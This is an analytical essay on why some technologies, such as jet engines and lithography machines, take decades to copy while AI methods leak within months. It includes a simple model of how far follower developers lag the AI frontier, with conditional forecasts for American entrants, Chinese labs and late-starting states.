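China has copied both early and modern jet engines. A factory in Shenyang opened in 1954 and produced China's first turbojet, the WP-5, two years later, according to Aero Engines AZ, a website about engine makers. The modern engine, the Spey, took more than 30 years. China was poorer in 1954 than in 1975, when it started on the Spey, so poverty alone cannot explain the difference. The Soviet Union was training China's engineers when they made the WP-5, while the Spey factory kept its British advisers away from production.

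Holderness and colleagues say that China's aircraft engines have historically been about 30 years behind Western ones, but that its efforts to develop marine gas turbines, which use similar but less complex technology, seem to have taken closer to 15 years. The country and much of the underlying engineering are the same in both cases, so the extra delay probably comes from the demands of aircraft engines.

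Slow feedback is one of those demands. Soviet engineers were testing a copy of another Rolls-Royce engine, the Derwent, by the end of 1947. Uneven combustion soon cracked its combustion chambers, so they found that fault quickly. Finding an alloy was harder, because their first substitute withstood the heat but still crept. Modern blades must resist creep for thousands of hours at much higher temperatures. Certification tests for China's CJ-1000A airliner engine cover icing and bird strikes, among other things, but 于 reports that airlines will have to fly the engine on real routes to check its fuel economy and maintenance.

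### Complexity or slow feedback?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), they say that a cooling hole of the wrong diameter, or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld, can cause a catastrophe. A perfect component can also corrode because of the metal next to it.

*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), by the economist Richard Nelson, asks why know-how has advanced enormously in some fields and very little in others, such as teaching. It attributes the difference mainly to feedback. People make progress when they can easily test an idea away from the place where they will use it, and trust the result. They could use lime juice to prevent scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because "drink lime juice" is an instruction that anybody can follow and test. A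 teaching method that works in one school often fails in another, and nobody can say exactly what made it work. Nelson was explaining how know-how advances, not how it leaks, but a follower that lacks part of the know-how has to rediscover it, so the same conditions should help.

Complexity alone does not seem enough to cause a very long delay. Chipmaking is extremely complex, yet SMIC's 14- and 7-nanometre chips came only four to five years after the leaders'. Quick feedback may be part of the reason, since a chipmaker can find out within months whether a batch works, but SMIC also had ASML's machines and experienced recruits.

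Complexity and slow feedback also make each other worse. Suppose a follower has to fix 20 faults one after another. If each fix takes two weeks, it needs 40 weeks, but if each takes a year, it needs 20 years. With only one fault, the slower feedback would add less than a year. The delay caused by slow feedback therefore depends on how much there is to learn.

### Checking a copy and making the tools

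Biologics take about twice as long to copy as small molecules. This could be because a copy is harder to check, or because makers of biologics have to do more of their learning in an expensive plant. Premarin supports the first explanation, since its generic won approval after FDA laboratories had developed a better test, but it doesn't rule out the second.

Chips and lithography machines differ mainly in what the follower can buy. A Chinese chipmaker could buy machines containing know-how it lacked, while a Chinese machine maker needed mirrors and light sources that few firms can make. Weak demand for Chinese machines also contributed to the difference.

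A country can have the know-how and still lack the tools. Holderness and colleagues describe how Russian engine firms lost production capability after the Soviet Union collapsed but kept their knowledge. Russia imported 80–90% of its machine tools between 2009 and 2019, which left its engine makers exposed to sanctions. China, by contrast, has had plenty of resources but too little technical knowledge.

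### Secrecy, help and determination

Secrecy doesn't explain well which technologies take longest to leak. The United States guarded nuclear weapons very closely, yet the Soviet Union tested a copy within four years. Rolls-Royce sold China the Spey jet engine with a licence and training, and China still needed more than 30 years. Help from the leader matters within a single technology, as the Chinese steel plants showed, but a difficult technology remains difficult even with that help.

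Political will is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Gillis told Gady that their most common critics, mostly political scientists, believed a country can master a technology if it has enough political will. The Gillis replied that some skills take long experience, however much a government wants them. China built a nuclear weapon in about nine years while its engine industry struggled. That could mean engines are harder to build, but it could equally reflect the priority that China's leaders gave to weapons and missiles.

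The way research is organised may also affect how quickly know-how spreads. Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026) describes a Chinese system that tied engine research to a particular aircraft and abandoned the research if the aircraft was cancelled. Engineers whose projects keep getting cancelled will learn slowly, whatever the technology.

The number of people who hold the know-how is the hardest feature to test. In the table, technologies that depend on thousands of people also need tools or materials that are hard to obtain, so no two technologies differ only in the number of people.

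### What can so few cases prove?

Comparing two similar cases that differ in one respect is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, objects that using it on a handful of cases requires assuming that causes always produce their effects, measurements contain no errors, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. All four assumptions are doubtful here, because chance decided which Chinese steel plants received training, many of the dates are approximate, most delays have several plausible causes, and complexity interacts with slow feedback.

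There are also too few cases to separate the causes. Even if each of the table's last five columns had only two possible entries, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has eight rows. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars often choose cases for practical reasons and pair them afterwards. The pairs above have the same weakness, because they were chosen with the outcomes already known. How cases are chosen matters because, in simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some selection rules were much more reliable than others.

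Looking closely at what happened within a single case partly avoids these problems. With the TEA laser and Fogbank, people eventually identified the missing detail. That is good evidence that missing know-how caused a delay, even without a second case for comparison, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Were the cases chosen for being hard?

Jet engines and lithography machines are famous partly because they are hard to copy, and studying mainly such cases can mislead in two ways.

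Choosing cases by their outcome can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. The governments of these countries all kept tight control over workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% across a broad sample of developing countries, where the relationship was slightly negative. Similarly, all the slow cases here involve tacit knowledge, but so did the TEA laser, which a laboratory could learn to build from a few visits.

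Choosing cases by their outcome can also make a real cause look weak. In an illustration in *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996), the outcome rises by 0.77 points for each extra point of the cause. Among cases with an outcome of at least 120 on a 200-point scale, it rises by just 0.18. Cases with little of the cause are in this group only if something else raised their score. Likewise, a product that is easy to test would be on a list of slow-spreading technologies only if something else, such as a legal barrier, had delayed it. Anyone studying only that list would underestimate how much ease of testing matters.

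Including small-molecule drugs and early engines reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. The Yale survey is a better check because it covered 130 industries that weren't chosen for being slow. Few of the managers surveyed expected a rival to need more than five years, and Agarwal and Gort also found that competitors entered recent markets quickly, so delays of decades are exceptional.

The Gillis faced a similar objection to their comparison of *Dreadnought* with the F-22. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) suggested that precision-guided weapons were a better modern match for the battleship, and noted that China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. The Gillis had told Gady that they chose China because its foreign investment, trade and spying should have made it an easy case for their opponents. This is a sensible use of a single case, because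 if copying is slow even under such good conditions, the claim that it is now easy must be wrong, at least for stealth fighters. But the case cannot show which feature of the fighter made copying slow.

### Where AI training fits

AI training resembles the fast cases more than the slow ones. Researchers can test many ideas on small models within days, which is close to Nelson's ideal of a cheap test done outside the setting where the technology is used. These tests are useful only if their results hold at larger scale, and OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on model size shows that they may not. The largest training runs are more like jet engine tests, though they take months rather than years.

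A team can fix a new method much faster if small tests expose most of its faults. Suppose a new training method has ten faults, which the team fixes one at a time. If nine show up in small, week-long experiments and the tenth only in a three-month run, the team needs about five months. If all ten showed up only in three-month runs, it would need two and a half years.

A follower can also check its copy easily by giving the same tasks to its own model and the leader's. But the US government's tests of DeepSeek's model showed that public test scores are a little like an engine's thrust, in that they are easier to match than reliability. Finding this out still took weeks rather than the years needed to wear out an engine.

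AI developers resemble chipmakers more than makers of lithography machines in their dependence on tools. They can buy or rent hardware with the know-how already built into it. If export controls cut them off completely from foreign hardware, they would have to rely on domestic chips, and their progress would depend partly on how soon their country could make better lithography machines.

People who know how to build frontier AI models often move between a few companies, many of them in the same city. They can pass on some valuable ideas in a conversation, but keeping a large training run stable probably takes a team. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of leading models, a method called distillation, which helps them in a way the leaders did not intend. Buying a jet engine gives a rival no comparable shortcut to casting its blades.

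Nearly all of these features favour quick copying, so the short lags in AI are unsurprising, but we cannot tell from them which feature matters most. Quick feedback also helps the leader improve, so a lag of a few months can leave a large gap in ability in AI but almost none in jet engines.

### Embargoed states and neighbouring firms

The slow cases mostly involve states under embargo, while AI's leading companies are neighbours that hire one another's staff. This helps explain the very short lags between American companies, but it explains less of the difference between technologies. Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, while China's delays in engines and lithography run to decades. Export controls apply to all three, though they have been leakier for AI.

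Firms can also keep long leads without an embargo, as Nikon and Canon's failure with EUV showed. Four Western companies have powered most of the world's aircraft for half a century, according to Aakash's *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*. Companies in other rich countries could have hired engineers from those four and bought the same machine tools, but none has displaced them. This is presumably partly because developing a new engine is very expensive and risky, and because airlines prefer suppliers with a long record of reliability, which a newcomer can build only by keeping engines in service for years.

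## How should one forecast when others can train frontier models?

How far a follower lags behind the AI frontier depends mainly on how much compute it has and how late it learns the leader's methods. A simple model combines the two to estimate this gap. The model is too crude to predict a date by itself, but it shows which facts would change a forecast most.

### A model of the gap

The model measures a developer's strength by its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its methods become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. In logarithms, these growth rates add. If c is the yearly growth in the log of compute and a is the yearly growth in the log of efficiency, the log of the leader's effective compute rises by c + a every year, which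 in this example is ln 4 + ln 3 = ln 12.

The follower has 1/G as much compute as the leader. Distillation makes that compute go e times as far (e is only a label here, not the number 2.718). The follower also gets each of the leader's methods K years late, counting the time it needs to train a new model with them, and in K years the log of the leader's efficiency rises by aK. The follower's total shortfall, in logs, is ln(G/e) + aK. The leader covers c + a of that distance each year, so it was at the follower's present level L years ago, where

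L = (ln(G/e) + aK) / (c + a)

If G = 10 and e = 3, which are close to Anson Ho's rough guesses for developers that are short of compute, a follower that got every method immediately (K = 0) would be about 6 months behind. It would be about 8.5 months behind if methods reached it half a year late, and about 22 months behind if they reached it three years late.

Each extra month of delay therefore adds a/(a + c), or 0.44, of a month to the gap, because the follower's compute keeps growing whether or not it learns anything. If methods stopped leaking and the follower invented none of its own, K would grow by a year every year and the gap by about 5 months a year. At that rate, the gap would take almost 23 years to grow by a decade.

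### Current estimates

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). That growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of it since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and without that third, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can outgrow the chip supply only while the leading companies take a larger share of the chips or use more of their own share for training.

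The usual estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base this on language models tested between 2012 and 2023, when the compute needed halved about every eight months. The estimate therefore predates reasoning models.

The table gives the gap in months for several pairs of growth rates, with G = 10 and e = 3 throughout. The bottom row uses one interpretation, explained below, of an outside evaluator's recent estimate of progress at Anthropic.

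| Compute, per year | Methods, per year | K = 0 | K = 6 months | K = 3 years | Added each year if methods stop leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 5.8 | 8.5 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 5× | 3× | 5.3 | 7.8 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.2 | 10.4 | 27 | 6.5 |
| 5× | 34× | 2.8 | 6.9 | 28 | 8.2 |

The measured gap between Chinese and frontier models is poor evidence of how fast methods leak, because the K it implies depends heavily on how much the follower gains from distillation, and nobody knows that gain precisely enough. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. If compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold, running the formula backwards from that gap gives a K of about four months, which would leave only a month for learning a method if retraining takes three. But K would be zero if distillation only doubled the follower's efficiency, and nearly ten months if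 it gave a fivefold gain.

### What the model leaves out

Compute is of little use to a team that lacks the skill to keep a large training run stable. The formula ignores this, so it implies that any group with a tenth of the leader's chips is only months behind, even if nobody there has ever trained a model. For such a group, the formula applies only after the years it takes to build a competent team.

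The model also assumes that a method helps everyone equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but very large ones four times as efficient. If the leader got a fourfold gain from such a technique and a smaller follower got only a threefold gain, the gap would be about 1.3 months longer than the formula gives.

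Methods do not improve smoothly either. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. When a leader finds a method like that, the gap widens suddenly, then shrinks once followers have learned the method. A gap measured at a single moment may therefore be unusually large or small.

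G can change too. If the leader went from ten times the follower's compute to twenty times, the gap would grow by about three months. The growth rates come from a few years of work by a few companies, so the model has nearly the same weakness as the lithography forecast, which relied on ASML's history alone.

### What compartments would cost

A leader can raise K by restricting who knows what. AI companies already do this to some extent, but Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. A single recruit from a rival may therefore know a good deal about its methods.

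Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider stricter compartmentalisation the main defence, because people can pass on an insight in conversation even if the servers are secure. They list 44 ways insights can leak and describe five levels of protection. The lower levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The top two might require isolated buildings shielded to stop electronic signals from leaking out, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need a government's help to reach these levels.

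Researchers who can't talk freely will also find fewer improvements. Suppose compartments doubled K from six months to a year but reduced the leader's yearly gain in methods from threefold to 2.5-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year, the follower's gap would rise from 7.8 to about 10 months. But after a year the leader would have 17% less effective compute than without them, and a close rival that hadn't adopted compartments might be ahead. Strict compartments therefore suit a leader that worries more about distant followers than about close rivals.

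### Faster progress at Anthropic

A leader can also pull away by improving faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

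Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

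If compute did not cause the acceleration, the model must attribute all of it to a. Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing fivefold a year and its methods threefold, and that scores rise in proportion to the log of effective compute. If scores now rise 1.9 times as fast, its methods would have to be improving about 34-fold a year, as in the bottom row of the table. A follower that gets methods six months late would be slightly closer in time, at 6.9 months behind instead of 7.8, but further behind in ability, with about a twentieth of the leader's effective compute instead of about a sixth.

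The 34-fold figure depends heavily on whose models are included. When METR added other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. By the same calculation, that would mean methods improve about ninefold a year.

A rival explanation also bears directly on K. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's went through a similar doubling only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it finally got large-scale reinforcement learning to work as well as OpenAI had, rather than because AI was helping with the research.

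If that is right, a method took about a year to have its full effect at a rich company in the same city, even though several companies had released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's. Those few months would roughly correspond to a first-copy lag, and the year to a competitive-production lag. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, so its attribution to AI deserves more weight, but outsiders can't check it.

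They can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company told METR it was removing confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. That material could show a rival which problems are worth working on, even though it doesn't explain how to train a model. Soviet managers used the American government's published history of the atomic bomb in much the same way, as a checklist. Anthropic evidently thought it knew things its rivals did not. It could be wrong, since OpenAI once misjudged how much its rivals knew about reasoning models.

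### Models held back from release

Followers learn a lot from released models, but they can distil only models they can query. Buck and Anders expect a company that gets well ahead to hold back its best models. They also note that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model.

Suppose a leader kept its best models to itself, so that followers learned its methods six months later than they do now. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the gap between them would grow by 2.4 months. If followers also lost the whole threefold gain from distillation, it would grow by another 4.9 months. Withholding the model's outputs would therefore widen the gap about twice as much as the six-month delay in learning its methods.

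Unreleased models also make the public record less reliable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times when recent internal models were added. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Anyone who compares only public models may see a steady gap while the real gap is growing.

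### Agents that bring the know-how with them

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could have the opposite effect because anyone can buy them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much agents can do of the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

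The success rate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for customers and 79% for monitoring training runs for problems. Keeping a large run going is probably one of the most tacit skills in AI training, and a follower would normally have to hire people who had done it before. If an agent can do part of that job, a follower can buy some of the know-how, as a chipmaker does when it buys a lithography machine.

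Expecting too much of this now would be a mistake. Noticing that a training run has gone wrong is easier than deciding what to change. OpenAI's agents also work with OpenAI's code and records, under people who know which tasks to give them. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the rise in success rates. It also said that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

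However, the agents on sale are getting better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, found that the skills useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The agents are also affordable for anyone who can pay for a frontier data centre. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, a team of 100 would spend about $60 million over 250 working days.

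Like any other source of efficiency, agents narrow the gap only if the follower gains more from them than the leader does. Among experienced teams the leader probably gains more, since it gets the best agents first and has more chips to run them on. Epoch AI suggested that this might widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. But the effect on an expert team is still moderate. In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents, which makes the agents worth about as much as having 1.4 times the compute. In the model, a follower without any agents would be only 1.6 months further behind.

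A team that could not otherwise finish a large run might gain much more, because agents could give it the minimum skill needed. The likely result is that more organisations can train large models, but most of them remain well behind the best. Companies that sell agents can also refuse customers they distrust. A follower can protect itself by using open-weight agents, which nobody can take back, but these are usually some months behind the best agents.

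### Three conditional forecasts

The table applies the model to three followers, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year. The values of G, e and K are judgements, and so are the forecasts, which also allow for factors the model omits.

| Follower | G | e | K | Gap in the model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded American entrant | 3 | 1 | 6 months | 7 months | 4–10 months behind, two years after starting |
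| Leading Chinese laboratory | 10 | 3 | 6 months | 8 months | 5–12 months behind at the end of 2028 |
| State starting in 2027 | 30 | 3 | 18 months | 18 months | More than a year behind until at least 2032 |

If the American entrant gets at least a third as much compute as a leading company and hires a team that has already trained frontier models, it has perhaps a two-in-three chance of being within ten months of the frontier after two years. Meta's new laboratory rebuilt its methods in nine months, but it inherited staff and data centres that a start-up would have to assemble.

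A shortage of chips need not stop a new entrant from training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. To have a third as much compute as OpenAI, an entrant would have needed about 3–5% of the world's supply. That is an enormous amount, but most of the supply was probably outside those five companies. If the leading companies take a much larger share, as Epoch AI thinks they may, forecasters should expect entrants to take longer.

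The most encouraging sign that a developer will be able to train frontier models would be a signed contract for a very large cluster, followed by the arrival of a whole group of engineers who have kept long training runs stable. Hiring famous researchers would be weaker evidence, especially if they soon leave. Good scores on unpublished tests would be better evidence than those on public tests.

The forecast for the leading Chinese laboratory assumes that export controls remain about as strict as they are now. The gap has perhaps a 70% chance of falling within the stated range, and is more likely to be above that range than below it. If the laboratory had a fifteenth of the leader's compute and distillation gave it only a 1.5-fold gain, it would be almost 13 months behind in the model. A successful crackdown on distillation would therefore be a reason to forecast a longer gap, as would a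 growing difference in scores on tests that developers cannot prepare for.

More chips would shorten the lag. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Epoch AI, which also found trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. But the Chinese government could change the forecast without importing anything, by giving half of the country's compute to one laboratory. That laboratory would have about 5% of the world's supply, a third to a half of OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. In the model, with G = 2.5 and K at six months, it would be 6.5 months behind even without distillation. News that Chinese companies were pooling their chips would therefore be at least as important as news of a better Chinese lithography machine, which would take years to affect the supply.

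A Chinese laboratory might also take the lead in methods. If it demonstrated something as useful as reasoning models first, and American companies took months to match it, K would no longer describe the relationship correctly.

The state that starts late has money but no laboratory with experience of large training runs. It would need several years to obtain chips and power and to build a team, and the 18-month figure would apply only after that. It has perhaps a one in ten chance of being within a year of the frontier by the end of 2031. If the leader's methods are improving 34-fold a year, the gap would still be about 18 months, but the state would have about 1/2,000 of the leader's effective compute instead of 1/50.

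Reaching the level of today's best models is much easier. Suppose the state can afford only a hundredth of the compute used to train the best model of 2026, and never buys more. If the compute needed for a given level falls threefold a year, the state will reach that level in about four years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimated that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the state would need only 13 to 20 months. Some of these models were probably distilled from stronger ones, so the wait would be longer if the state couldn't query stronger models.

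Large purchases of chips would be weak evidence that such a state was close, just as Libya's purchases of nuclear equipment were. Even a mediocre large model that its own staff had trained from scratch would be a better sign, because it would show that the team had crossed the threshold. If a team with no frontier experience did this mainly with AI agents it had bought, forecasters would need to shorten their timelines for every late starter, probably by years.
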